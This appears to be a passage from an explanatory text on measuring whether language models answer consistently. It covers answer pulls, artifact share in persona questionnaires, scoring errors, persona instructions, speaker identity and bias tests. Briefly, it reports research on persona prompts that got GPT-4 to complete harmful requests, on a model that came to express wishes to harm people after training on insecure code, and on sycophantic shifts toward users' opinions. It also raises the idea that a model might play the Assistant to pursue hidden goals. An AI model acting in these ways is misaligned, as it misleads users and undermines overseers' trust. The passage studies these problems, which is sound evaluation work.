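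A tester could try to avoid the problem with a strict negation, such as "Is this story not ready to publish?". The two questions then have exactly opposite truth conditions, but "no" becomes ambiguous, because it can mean "no, it isn't ready" or "no, that's wrong". Huang avoided negation in the pairs that had to be written for the study. Questions worded without negation are clearer but not quite opposite, so using both kinds is safer than relying on one.

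### Easy questions hide the pull

A model with a strong pull towards "yes" can still score b = 0 if the dilemmas are easy for it. Huang describes this with a curve that depends on three quantities. The model's stance, θ, comes from the separate ratings of acceptability. The strength of the pull is m, and s says how far the stance must move from the midpoint before the model's verdicts become nearly unanimous:

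p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

A model with m = 0.2 and s = 0.25 that is undecided on a dilemma (θ = 0) favours the act in 69% of runs under one question and 31% under the other, so b = 0.38. If it strongly supports the act (θ = 0.8), the figures are 98% and 92%, and b is less than 0.07. The pull is equally strong in both cases, but it changes the verdict less often when the model already strongly supports the act.

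A low average pull is more informative when the model was close to undecided on most of the dilemmas, which matters when comparing models. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash both had average pulls near zero on yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so its low average is informative. Gemini was close to undecided on only three, and Huang's fitted curves suggest that it had large pulls that didn't show on the other 15. GPT-5.4-mini did lean towards the affirmative verdict by 0.22 when it answered in letters.

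The same problem arises with any trait. If all hundred stories are clearly bad, a model may call every one "not ready" under every format. A tester who wants to know whether formatting can change the model's verdicts should include stories for which the verdict is likely to be uncertain.

### Comparing format with the thing being measured

A pull of 0.2 may be serious or trivial, depending on how much the answers vary because of what the test is meant to measure. Schwager and colleagues put both kinds of variation on one scale. They asked 13 small, openly available models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to fill in personality questionnaires as five invented people. They counted the differences between these personas as the signal, a choice that a tester could dispute.

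Each persona came in five wordings. The researchers combined these with five versions of the task instruction, five wordings of each questionnaire item ("Is talkative" also appeared as "Has a lot to say") and five sets of option symbols, such as 1–5, A–E and I–V. With five variants in each of five components, every item had 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts.

They read off the probability that the model gave to each of the five options, rather than collecting written answers, and measured how many steps along the scale these probabilities moved between prompts. If one prompt puts all the probability on "agree" and another puts it all on "strongly agree", the distance is one step. For the Big Five Inventory, a standard 44-item questionnaire, supposedly equivalent prompts with the same persona differed by 0.50 to 1.05 steps on average, depending on the model, which is a lot on a scale with only five options.

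To compare the components, they calculated R² for each, the share of all the variation that it explains. A component has a high R² if prompts with the same variant of it get similar answers, while prompts with different variants do not. The artifact share is then

artifact share = A / (A + R²₍persona₎)

where A is the sum of R² for persona wording, task instruction, item wording and option symbols. Suppose the instruction explains 20% of the variation, the symbols 10%, the item wording 3%, the persona wording 2% and the persona itself 15%. Then A = 0.35 and the artifact share is 0.35 / 0.50, or 70%.

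In most of the 13 models, task instructions and option symbols changed the answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions, and the Llama models to symbols. The persona had more influence on the answers in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters some items had an artifact share above 50%, which Schwager and colleagues take to mean that the format influenced the answers more than the persona did.

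The threshold is not entirely neutral, because it compares four components combined with one. If all five components explained the same amount, the artifact share would be 80%. A tester who left out one of the four would get a lower share from the same model. The result also depends on how much the five personas differ in the trait, and Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their persona descriptions may contain too little information about personality. The artifact share also excludes variation from combinations of components, such as an instruction that has an effect only with Roman numerals. It is better suited to comparing models on one fixed set of prompts than to deciding whether any model has a stable trait.

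### Is equivalence most doubtful where it matters least?

Schwager and colleagues can't prove that their variants are equivalent, but they argue that the doubtful cases have little effect on the results. Rewordings of a persona or an item are the easiest to dispute, and they changed the answers least. Most of the variation comes from option symbols, which have nothing to do with personality, and from task instructions, whose equivalence the researchers consider "close to definitional".

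The example above supports the first half of this argument. Leaving out both kinds of rewording would reduce the artifact share only from 70% to 67%, but leaving out the task instructions would reduce it to 50%. The share therefore depends heavily on whether the instructions are equivalent.

The wording of the five instructions gives reason to doubt that they are equivalent. One tells the model to "respond in a way that matches your description", which the other four don't, so a model that follows the persona more closely after reading it is following the instruction. Another includes an example question about whether the model is someone who likes to spend time with others, which is close to an item about extraversion, one of the traits being tested. Some instructions ask how far the model agrees with a statement, while others ask how accurately the statement describes it. Researchers use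 all these forms, so the study gives a fair picture of how much published scores may depend on the choice. But some of the variation could be a reasonable response to different requests.

The small effect of rewording a persona doesn't show that the rewordings preserved its meaning either. One persona is a 28-year-old who "sometimes" puts off reviewing her finances. In one of her rewritten descriptions, she has "financial struggles" and bears "the heavy weight of economic pressure", and her age is gone. The two versions describe different people, at least for questions about anxiety. The models' answers may have barely changed because the models made little use of the description. Schwager and colleagues make the same point about their smallest Llama model, saying that its answers hardly changed under some edits because it failed to process them.

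Changing the symbols preserves meaning more clearly than changing any of the other three components. The switch from 1–5 to A–E adds no information about personality, and the prompt states what every symbol stands for. Even if a critic rejected all the other variants, the symbol results would still be evidence that format influences these models.

Schwager and colleagues add that exact equivalence would be "self-defeating" as a goal, because a model that couldn't distinguish two prompts would answer them identically and leave nothing to measure. This argument treats equivalent prompts as if they had to be indistinguishable. Prompts with the options 1–5 and A–E are easy to distinguish, yet they can be exactly equivalent for measuring a personality trait, and an invariance test needs such pairs. The argument is a good objection to requiring identical prompts, but it doesn't justify accepting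 variants that differ in something the trait depends on.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Hua and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Schwager and colleagues, argue that research has exaggerated how sensitive models are to prompts, and they blame two common scoring methods. Exact matching accepts an answer only in the expected form, so a program that looks for "B" may reject "My answer is B". Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, instead of checking a written answer. If an edit changes how a model phrases its reply, either method can record a change of opinion that didn't happen.

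In Huang's data, when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered with + and −, it often put a backslash in front of the sign. A strict program could read only 12% of these answers, but one that ignored the backslash could read 97.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning, the strict program failed on 2,400 responses to yes-or-no questions, and 2,399 of them contained a clear answer inside formatting marks. These failures were more common for some versions of the question than for others, so they could have been mistaken for an effect of wording.

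The objection applies to Schwager and colleagues, who scored answers by their probabilities and switched reasoning off. They note that two of the Qwen models gave almost all their probability to the permitted options and were still unstable. The instability is therefore unlikely to come simply from the models favouring responses outside those options. But the most probable symbol can differ from the answer a model would write out, and the researchers leave open whether formatting would dominate under another scoring method.

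Scoring is unlikely to explain all of the instability, since Shen and colleagues also found it in generated text. Huang also scored answers that the models had written, and a program that misreads punctuation would not turn a balanced set of verdicts into "no" on almost every question.

Huang's remedy is to have the model describe in free text what it would do, then have a second model classify the reply. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored and never put a reply on opposite sides. The resulting stances also correlated with the models' numerical ratings, typically at 0.87. These are averages over twelve ways of asking, so they don't show that each reply would stay the same if the wording changed. The method also replaces the question "Do you approve?" with "What would you do?", which may measure a different trait.

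The easiest precaution for a tester who finds many flips is to read some of the replies behind them. The scoring needs repair if the model wrote the same verdict in two forms. Better scoring won't remove the flip, however, if the model clearly changed its verdict because the options were swapped.

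## Persona instructions

A persona instruction is an instruction to answer as a certain character or kind of person. Suppose a model scores 4.5 out of 5 for agreeableness on a questionnaire, but only 2 when the tester tells it to answer as a gruff sea captain. The meaning of the drop depends on why the tester used the persona, and researchers use personas for at least four purposes.

| Role of the persona | What the drop to 2 means | What no drop would have meant |
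|---|---|---|
| A signal for the test to detect | The questionnaire can tell the characters apart | The questionnaire is insensitive |
| A stress that a stable trait should survive | The model's agreeableness is unstable | The model's agreeableness is stable |
| One context among many | The model's tendency lies somewhere between 2 and 4.5 | The model's tendency hardly depends on context |
| A change in whose trait the test measures | The captain is less agreeable than the usual assistant | The model did not play the captain |

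Schwager and colleagues treated personas as the only part of the prompt that should change the answers. Tosato and colleagues varied personas alongside question order and paraphrasing to test whether models behave consistently. The Ethics Engine tool uses personas as a range of contexts. When Sharma and colleagues had models fill in a stigma scale as invented people, they were measuring the stigma of those people, not of the models.

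These roles are incompatible, since they call for opposite readings of an unchanged score.

### Whose trait is it?

The disagreement comes from an unstated choice about what has the trait. It could be the trained model, meaning the program and everything it does under any prompt; the default assistant, meaning the character that answers when nobody has assigned another one; or the character named in the prompt.

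If the trait belongs to the named character, the character's description is one of the features in the rule. Replacing the captain with a kindergarten teacher changes that feature, so the edit is relevant. Rewording the captain's description is an irrelevant edit as long as it still describes the same character.

If the trait belongs to the default assistant, the rule applies only while the assistant is answering. It doesn't apply when the model is told to be the captain, so the new score is neither a pass nor a failure. Other persona instructions, such as "You are Max, an assistant at a bank", change a name and a workplace but still have the model answer as an assistant, and the tester can classify them like any other edit.

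If the trait belongs to the trained model, the classification depends on what the tester claims. If the claim is that a model never explains how to make a poison, whatever character it plays, then every persona edit is irrelevant, and one fictional villain who gives a working recipe refutes the claim. Safety claims often need this form because users can assign characters too. Tosato and colleagues cite an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which persona prompts got GPT-4 to complete harmful requests 42.5% of the time. But a trained model can also have traits that involve the character. The earlier rule for agreeableness describes one, since it mentions the model's role, so the sea captain persona is relevant to it.

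### The view that a model enacts characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out the case for attributing traits to characters. A model first learns to predict text, and doing this well requires predicting what many kinds of people and fictional characters would say. Developers then train it on conversations with users, which picks out and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, users mostly interact with the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to ascribe beliefs and goals to that character, as readers do with characters in a novel, but they are warier of ascribing them to the underlying model.

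Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from odd side effects of training. A model trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code. Someone who adds flaws to a program unasked is probably malicious, but someone who does it on request is just following instructions.

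One objection is that some behaviour is hard to explain by any character's personality. Asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions. Huang found a similar pull towards the word "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Marks and colleagues reply that a model can try to portray the Assistant and do it badly, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. This may be right, but if we treat every lapse that no human would make as bad acting, very little could count against the theory. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They leave open, for example, the possibility that the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to pursue those goals.

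### A disposition that persists across characters

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, tested whether a model's own tendencies still show when it plays a character. They stopped 40 short stories and drama scripts partway through and had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, they also recorded what the model did without the character's personality and goals, when it had only a name, a location and factual memories. A judge model rated how assertive each action was on a five-label scale: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross a line (for instance, by force or deception).

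Depending on the model, 80% to 86% of actions fitted the character. This is not strong evidence that the persona controls behaviour, because in about three-quarters of decisions the action taken without the persona also fitted. The persona demonstrably changed the action to one that fitted in only 7% to 18% of decisions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time. However, crossing a line is the top of the scale, so any mismatch there has to be milder. At the bottom, when a persona called for yielding, the figures imply that the character pushed harder 33% of the time. The mismatches at both ends could reflect a pull towards the middle of the scale instead of caution.

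The stories' endings are better evidence of caution. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill. By contrast, 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central tension. The same other model ran the surrounding world in every replay, so it may have contributed to the standstills.

The tendency, whether caution or moderation, appears in many different characters, so it makes sense to attribute it to the trained model. Zhang and colleagues could detect it only because they treated a change of persona as a relevant edit and compared each action with what would fit the character.

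### Reordered questions and assigned characters

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) collected over two million answers from models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters. The abstract gives the number of models as 25, but the method section lists 29. They used two questionnaires with five-point scales, the Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

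In the main condition, each model answered the questions one at a time in 250 random orders, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. The temperature was zero, so sampling noise should have contributed little. Other conditions used 100 paraphrases of each question, removed the earlier answers, turned on reasoning, or replaced items about human life with ones that suit a chatbot. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The five personas were an assistant, a Buddhist monk, a teacher, and two characters based on the diagnostic criteria for antisocial personality disorder and schizophrenia.

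Reordering the questions changed the answers even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, where the standard deviation for a question still exceeded 0.3. Smaller models varied more. A model that answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the variation in the largest models is roughly that large or somewhat larger. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the mean could show up as sudden shifts in behaviour, but three standard deviations of 0.3 is 0.9, less than one step on the scale.

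The next table compares each persona with the assistant, and its last column covers how much the answers varied between runs. Tosato and colleagues' tables give the direction and statistical significance of these differences but not their size, so they don't show whether personas changed the scores more than reordering did.

| Persona | Positive traits, such as agreeableness | Negative traits, such as narcissism | Variation in answers |
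|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist monk | No significant difference | Lower | Lower |
| Teacher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Antisocial | Lower | Higher | No significant difference |
| Schizophrenia | Lower | Higher | Higher |

Reasoning mostly made answers more variable. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made models below 50 billion parameters less consistent and larger ones more consistent. The adapted questionnaires were about as unstable as the originals. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. This goes beyond the data, because the experiments varied prompts and model size without isolating any feature of architecture, and the larger models were steadier.

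If persona is a relevant edit, the antisocial character's low scores on positive traits are correct, and a model that kept the assistant's scores would have failed to play the part. Tosato and colleagues' finding that traits are "highly malleable" under persona prompts would then be about how well models can play a character.

Their main result still holds after the change. Reordering the questions shouldn't alter the teacher's personality any more than the assistant's, so variation within one persona still counts as instability.

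Tosato and colleagues' claim that misaligned personas are more variable is less well supported. Only the schizophrenia persona was significantly more variable than the assistant, and disorganised thinking is a symptom of schizophrenia, so a model playing that persona well might answer less consistently. They suggest that inconsistency could serve as a marker of misalignment, but here it could equally show that the model followed the instruction. The exact instruction also matters, and a chart in the published version labels a persona "Depression" where the text has schizophrenia.

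### Averaging over characters

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025), in *The Ethics Engine*, present software that gives models psychological questionnaires under personas such as "an extremely conservative person in the US". They compare this to the way psychologists ask about one trait in many wordings and infer what the answers have in common. They argue that although a model's answers vary with context, the mean and spread reveal "a psychological center of gravity". They treat the variation as informative, not as an error to remove.

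An average over personas depends on which personas the tester includes. Suppose a model scores 2 out of 7 for authoritarianism when playing a liberal and 6 when playing a conservative, for an average of 4. If the tester adds a second conservative persona that also scores 6, the average rises to 4.7, though the model hasn't changed. If the model mimicked every persona perfectly, the average would reflect only the tester's choice of personas. The average would be more meaningful if the personas came from an outside source, such as a sample of those that businesses actually assign to a model.

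Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos also write that a model's answers when playing a progressive show what it has learned about progressives' attitudes to authority. On this reading, the score measures the model's knowledge of a group, which can be checked against human data. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh used the software to make this comparison for GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok. With an extreme right-wing persona, the models scored unrealistically high on right-wing authoritarianism. In neutral conditions, they scored about half as high as people. Averaging the two scores would hide both the error in portraying a group and the low neutral score, which is evidence about the default assistant.

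### From questionnaires to replies

A persona may change a questionnaire score in the expected way without changing how the model answers users. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave seven openly available models eight demographic personas. They measured how each persona shifted ten values, such as power and benevolence, and compared the shifts with differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey.

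They measured the values with a standard 40-item questionnaire and with 104 real queries, many of them requests for advice. Each query had five prewritten replies that earlier research had linked to particular values, and the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply. The second method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, but it doesn't show what the models would have written freely.

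In the table, 1 means that a persona shifted the values in the same pattern as in people, 0 means that the two patterns were unrelated, and −1 means that the persona produced the opposite pattern.

| Persona | Questionnaire | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
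| Below university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

The personas changed the probabilities of the replies, but not in a human pattern. One possible reason is that the instruction shifted the replies in the same way whichever group it named. If men differ from the average in one direction, women must differ from it in the other, so such a shift would match one sex and oppose the other. The results for gender, politics and education all show this pattern of one group matched and the other opposed. Song and colleagues could test this explanation with a persona that has no demographic content, which would serve the same purpose as Shaw and colleagues' neutral narratives.

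Song and colleagues also found that it is easy to tell what questionnaire items measure. An item about having "a forgiving nature", for example, plainly concerns agreeableness. Models' average scores for recognising the value or trait behind questionnaire items were between 0.69 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.09 for the queries and replies. A model that has learned what older people tend to value can easily apply this to an item that names the value. This would explain the gap in the table, although the researchers did not test persona shifts on items with the clues removed.

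Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between what characters told an interviewer and what they did. The persona of one character, Isolde Varne, places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and received a perfect score. But when her persona called for force, she backed down, as did the model without her persona. Across 546 pairings of a character with a model, the interview score hardly predicted how often the persona changed an action, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.09. Testers therefore have to measure behaviour to find out whether a persona changes it.

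### There is no neutral baseline

Testers measure a persona's effect by comparing the model's answers under that persona with its answers to a prompt that supposedly has none. *SAC* (2025), which presents a method for adjusting personality traits in models, calls a model with no assigned trait "neutral, uninduced" and takes its answers to show its inherent tendencies.

With an empty system prompt, a model still plays the character its developers trained it to play. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern in models' internal activity that tracks how much the current character resembles an assistant. The default character was at one extreme of this range, near helpful professionals. A persona may therefore seem to lower agreeableness only because the default character was unusually agreeable.

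Adding "You are a helpful assistant" to the system prompt makes the baseline explicit but no more neutral. The Big Five Inventory includes the item "is helpful and unselfish with others", which this prompt practically answers for the model. The Ethics Engine has a "Neutral" condition that tells the model it has "no particular political bias", which is an instruction to play someone politically unbiased. The task instruction can also suggest a character. Tosato and colleagues' prompt begins "You are participating in a psychological evaluation", which may make a model answer as a human volunteer would.

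The tester should choose the baseline that fits the claim. For a claim about a chatbot that people use, that means the system prompt its users get. If the tester has no such prompt, running the test both with an empty system prompt and with "You are a helpful assistant" will show how much the result depends on the choice.

### Matching persona edits to the claim

The table applies this to the test with the hundred weak stories, in which an honest verdict is "not ready".

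| Claim | How to treat persona edits | What counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The default assistant gives honest verdicts | Leave out personas that replace the assistant. Include small changes, such as a new name, if the rule makes them irrelevant | The assistant calls a weak story ready |
| Every character the model can play gives honest verdicts | Put all personas in the invariance set, including ones chosen to break the claim | Any character calls a weak story ready |
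| The model plays a strict magazine editor who gives honest verdicts | Treat rewordings of the editor's description as irrelevant and changes to the character as relevant | The editor calls a weak story ready, or the verdict changes when only the wording of the description does |

When testing the default assistant, the tester has to decide before seeing any answers which personas replace it with another character. Otherwise, they could blame every verdict of dishonesty on a persona.

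The claim that the model is honest in every character is the hardest to support. Finding it honest in a hundred characters would show only that dishonest ones are probably rare among similar characters, and a user who wants flattery can search for an exception. If the claim isn't meant to cover characters whose descriptions require lying, the tester has to say so before the test begins.

If the model plays a flattering literary agent and calls all hundred stories ready, this refutes the claim about every character. It does not count against the default assistant or the magazine editor, because neither gave those verdicts.

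## Who is asking: speaker identity, politeness and language

Some prompt edits change who seems to be asking a question, rather than who answers it, as a persona instruction does. These edits may describe the user, make the user more or less polite, or switch to another language. In the test with the hundred weak stories, the writer might mention, without changing the story, that she is a grandmother, that she used to edit a magazine, or that she thinks the story is ready.

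The remarks give the model different kinds of information. Being a grandmother places the writer in a group, having edited a magazine suggests expertise, and "I think it's ready" is an opinion on the question the model has to answer. A tester should vary these separately. If a prompt includes "As a former magazine editor, I think it's ready" and the verdict changes, the tester can't tell whether the model responded to the job or the opinion.

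### When a user's opinion is evidence

An adviser who always agrees with the client is of little use, so many testers would put the user's opinion in the invariance set. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) do this for moral advice in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They took 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face, and simulated 48,000 conversations with four models. In some conversations, the model's scripted reply was "Well, what do you think you should do?", and the user answered that they should or should not take the action. A judge model then rated the final advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

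Advice from GPT-5.4 Pro and two Gemini models moved towards the user's opinion by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Advice from Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly. New facts relevant to the decision moved the advice by up to 0.66 points on average, and remarks about the weather had no effect.

Claude may not deserve full credit for its result. In the dilemmas about AI agents, its answers moved only 0.15 points when a new fact favoured the action, so it may simply have been reluctant to recommend acting in those cases, regardless of who or what argued for the action.

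Tennant and colleagues claim that the models adjusted their reasons as well as their verdicts to suit the user. A judge model detected more language justifying the user's preferred view when the user had stated one. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because a reply can hardly justify a view that the user never gave.

The case for treating an opinion as relevant is that people sometimes know things they leave out. How much an opinion should count depends on how much likelier the user is to hold it when it is true:

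odds after = odds before × P(user holds the opinion if it is true) / P(user holds the opinion if it is false)

Suppose a nurse tells the model that a dose is safe. Suppose also that nurses like her call 80% of safe doses safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones. Her statement is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as likely if the dose is safe as if it is unsafe. If the model had no other information and gave the dose even odds of being safe, it should now be 80% confident that it is. But if the model had already read the patient's chart and put the odds at 99 to 1 against, her opinion should lower them only to about 25 to 1 against. The model should still judge the dose unsafe, but with less confidence. If she based her opinion on the same chart, it should change the odds even less.

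A writer who hopes to hear that her story is ready may well believe it is, whatever its quality. Her ratio is close to 1, and the model can read the whole story, so her opinion belongs in the invariance set for honesty.

The dilemmas in Tennant and colleagues' study leave more room for the user's opinion. The conversations end with "So what do I do?", and when the reasons on each side are balanced, it is defensible to let the user's own leaning decide the answer. Tennant and colleagues accept that an adviser needs to understand the user's preferences, but they expect the adviser to give the best available arguments whichever way the user leans. A tester could apply this standard by checking whether the model still mentions the strongest objection to the user's view.

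An edit can also reveal the user's opinion without stating it. Tennant and colleagues varied whether the user gave the argument for the action before or after the argument against it. When both arguments came in one message, their order made no significant difference to the average advice. When they came in separate messages, the models gave more weight to whichever came last. Tennant and colleagues count this as a failure, but note that a user who raises a new point later in a conversation might be trying to persuade the model. An objection raised after the model's first answer may show which way the user is leaning.

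The speaker's stated opinion belongs in the invariance set if the prompt already contains everything the verdict depends on. Otherwise, the tester should decide before running the test how much the opinion can plausibly change the model's confidence, and allow a change of that size.

### Claims of expertise

A user's expertise doesn't change the facts, but it can affect how much explanation they need and whether an answer is dangerous. The model usually can't check a claim of expertise, however. A nurse who asks what dose of a drug would be lethal may mention her job, but someone who wants to poison a relative may also claim to be a nurse. If both are equally likely to say it, the ratio is again 1 and the claim should change nothing.

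A rule for caution must specify whether it refers to the user's actual job or the job they claim to have. In a test of a hospital's own system, where only staff can log in, the tester can treat "I'm a nurse" as relevant. When the request is very dangerous and the chatbot is public, a tester could reasonably put the same sentence in the invariance set.

### Equal treatment and justified differences

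Tests for bias usually swap one group for another and require the same answer. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models, 32 of which assumed groups should be treated alike. Wang and colleagues argue that some differences should change the answer. For example, the American military draft applies to men but not women, and an employer who bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

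To test for this, they wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Let A be the number of questions in the first half on which the model picks the correct group, and W the number in the second half on which it wrongly picks either group. The two scores are

difference awareness = A / 1,000

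contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model that always answers "no difference" gets every question right in the second half, which resembles an ordinary fairness test, but has a difference awareness of 0. A model that always picks a group, and picks the correct one whenever there is one, has a difference awareness of 1 but a contextual awareness of 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5. A model needs high scores on both measures to show that it distinguishes between groups only when it should.

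Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B did best on existing fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. When told to avoid bias, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to saying that neither sex was.

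These questions name the groups being compared, whereas a speaker-identity edit changes the user's own group. The argument still holds when the user's group determines which facts are relevant. "Could I be drafted?" has different answers for an American man and an American woman, but "Is my story ready to publish?" doesn't.

Wang and colleagues also separate questions that facts or laws settle from questions that depend on a value. An example of the second kind is who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a Lakota tribal member or a white American. Someone who sees nothing wrong with wearing another culture's ceremonial dress would consider swapping the two groups irrelevant. A tester should therefore treat a change of group as relevant only after naming the fact, law or value that changes the answer, and should say so if it is a value.

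A reasonable list of irrelevant characteristics can still contain doubtful entries. *Robust or Suggestible?*, a study of whether social details affect models' predictions of drug side effects, classifies education, insurance, housing and religion as clinically irrelevant. Religion is easy to defend, but housing could matter because someone without a refrigerator may be unable to store insulin properly. A tester could make housing safer to include by stating in every prompt that the patient stores and takes the drug as directed.

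The question that follows the swap also affects the result. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) used stories that leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". It compared negative questions, such as who failed to understand a discussion, with neutral or positive ones. Scores above zero mean that a model's answers follow a stereotype, and scores below zero mean that they go against it. On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored 28 for negative questions and −13 for the others.

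A model could produce this pattern by tending to name the disabled person regardless of the question. It would then look prejudiced against disabled people under one kind of question and in favour of them under the other. Testers who swap groups should therefore ask both kinds. They should also check that the two wordings are equivalent. Lim and colleagues treat "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as equivalent, although a person can be both rational and emotional.

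### Irrelevant details in a patient's message

A change in how a patient writes can change the medical advice a model gives. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages in nine ways and asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed a test or other medical resource. The researchers also ran the unedited messages again, because a model's advice can vary even when the message stays the same. For six of the edits, the table shows how many percentage points more often the advice changed than it did in those reruns.

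| Edit | Manage at home? | Visit a clinic? | Test or other resource? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra blank space | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Blank space carries no medical information, so the first row is good evidence of instability under almost any definition of sound medical advice. The other rows need more care. Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases that involved conditions such as ovarian cancer before swapping gender, but sex can also affect the risk of illnesses that both men and women get. In one of their example messages, a 55-year-old woman asks when she would need medicine to prevent strokes caused by an irregular heartbeat. Doctors have often estimated that risk with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which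 adds a point for female sex.

The uncertain and colourful edits may change the symptoms described. A model was told to add phrases such as "kind of" and "maybe" for the uncertain version, and words such as "really" and "very" for the colourful version. "I'm really tired" describes a worse symptom than "I'm tired". The colourful edit changed advice about managing at home by only 6.5 points more than the blank-space baseline did, and the uncertain edit by only 3.4 points more. The margins of error are wide enough that the 3.4-point gap could be due to chance.

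MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions that patients manage at home. The paper itself reports an increase of that size in advice that changed in either direction. Changes towards managing at home rose by about 4.6 points on average.

The senior researcher, Marzyeh Ghassemi, told MIT News that in follow-up work the models were fragile to changes that human clinicians were robust to. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, with 36 medical students acting as the clinicians. They concluded that models were more sensitive than people to changes in gender and style.

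Their main measure of stability was mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the edited one well, but it also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a model recommends managing at home for the same 2% of patients before and after every edit. Its advice never changes, but its mutual information is only 0.14 bits. A group of people who recommend it for 40% of patients and change their advice for one patient in ten would score 0.51 bits.

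The models in MedPerturb almost never recommended managing at home, while the students recommended it about 37 percentage points more often. The students could therefore have scored higher on that question even if their advice changed more. A comparison of the two groups' flip rates, with sampling noise subtracted from each, would be easier to interpret.

### Politeness and rudeness

Politeness doesn't change the correct answer to a factual question, so it belongs in the invariance set for a test of factual accuracy. A model may still do worse when the tone changes. In another part of *The Medium is the Message*, models diagnosed patients from 1,333 cases. Exclamation marks lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers presented the case. But blank space lowered it by 7 to 9 points, so the drop can't be attributed to the models' reaction to an agitated tone.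 A tester who wants to isolate the effect of politeness needs a similar control, such as a neutral sentence of the same length as the courteous one.

A loss of accuracy also isn't necessarily a change in disposition. To tell them apart in the story test, the tester would have to add a hundred good stories. Suppose the model correctly classifies 90% of each kind of story when the writer is polite.

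| | Weak stories called "not ready" | Good stories called "ready" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite writer | 90% | 90% | Baseline |
| Rude writer, first possible result | 80% | 80% | The model is worse at judging stories |
| Rude writer, second possible result | 98% | 70% | The model has become harsher |

A tester who used only the weak stories would report that rudeness made the model more honest in the second case, because more of its verdicts were correct. The results for the good stories show that the model had become more inclined to say "not ready" about any story, good or weak.

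Capital letters can also make a writer sound upset. Tennant and colleagues capitalised some of the new considerations in their moral dilemmas and found no effect on the advice. In the medical study, however, capitals changed advice about managing at home by 5.4 points more than noise. The moral study used much newer models, but it also used a different task and capitalised only part of the conversation, so the contrast doesn't show that models have stopped reacting to tone.

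It is hard to make a prompt more polite without changing anything else. English speakers often soften a request with "maybe", "sort of" or "I could be wrong, but", which also makes them sound less certain. In a patient's message, that uncertainty may change the symptoms described. A safer edit adds only "please" and "thank you".

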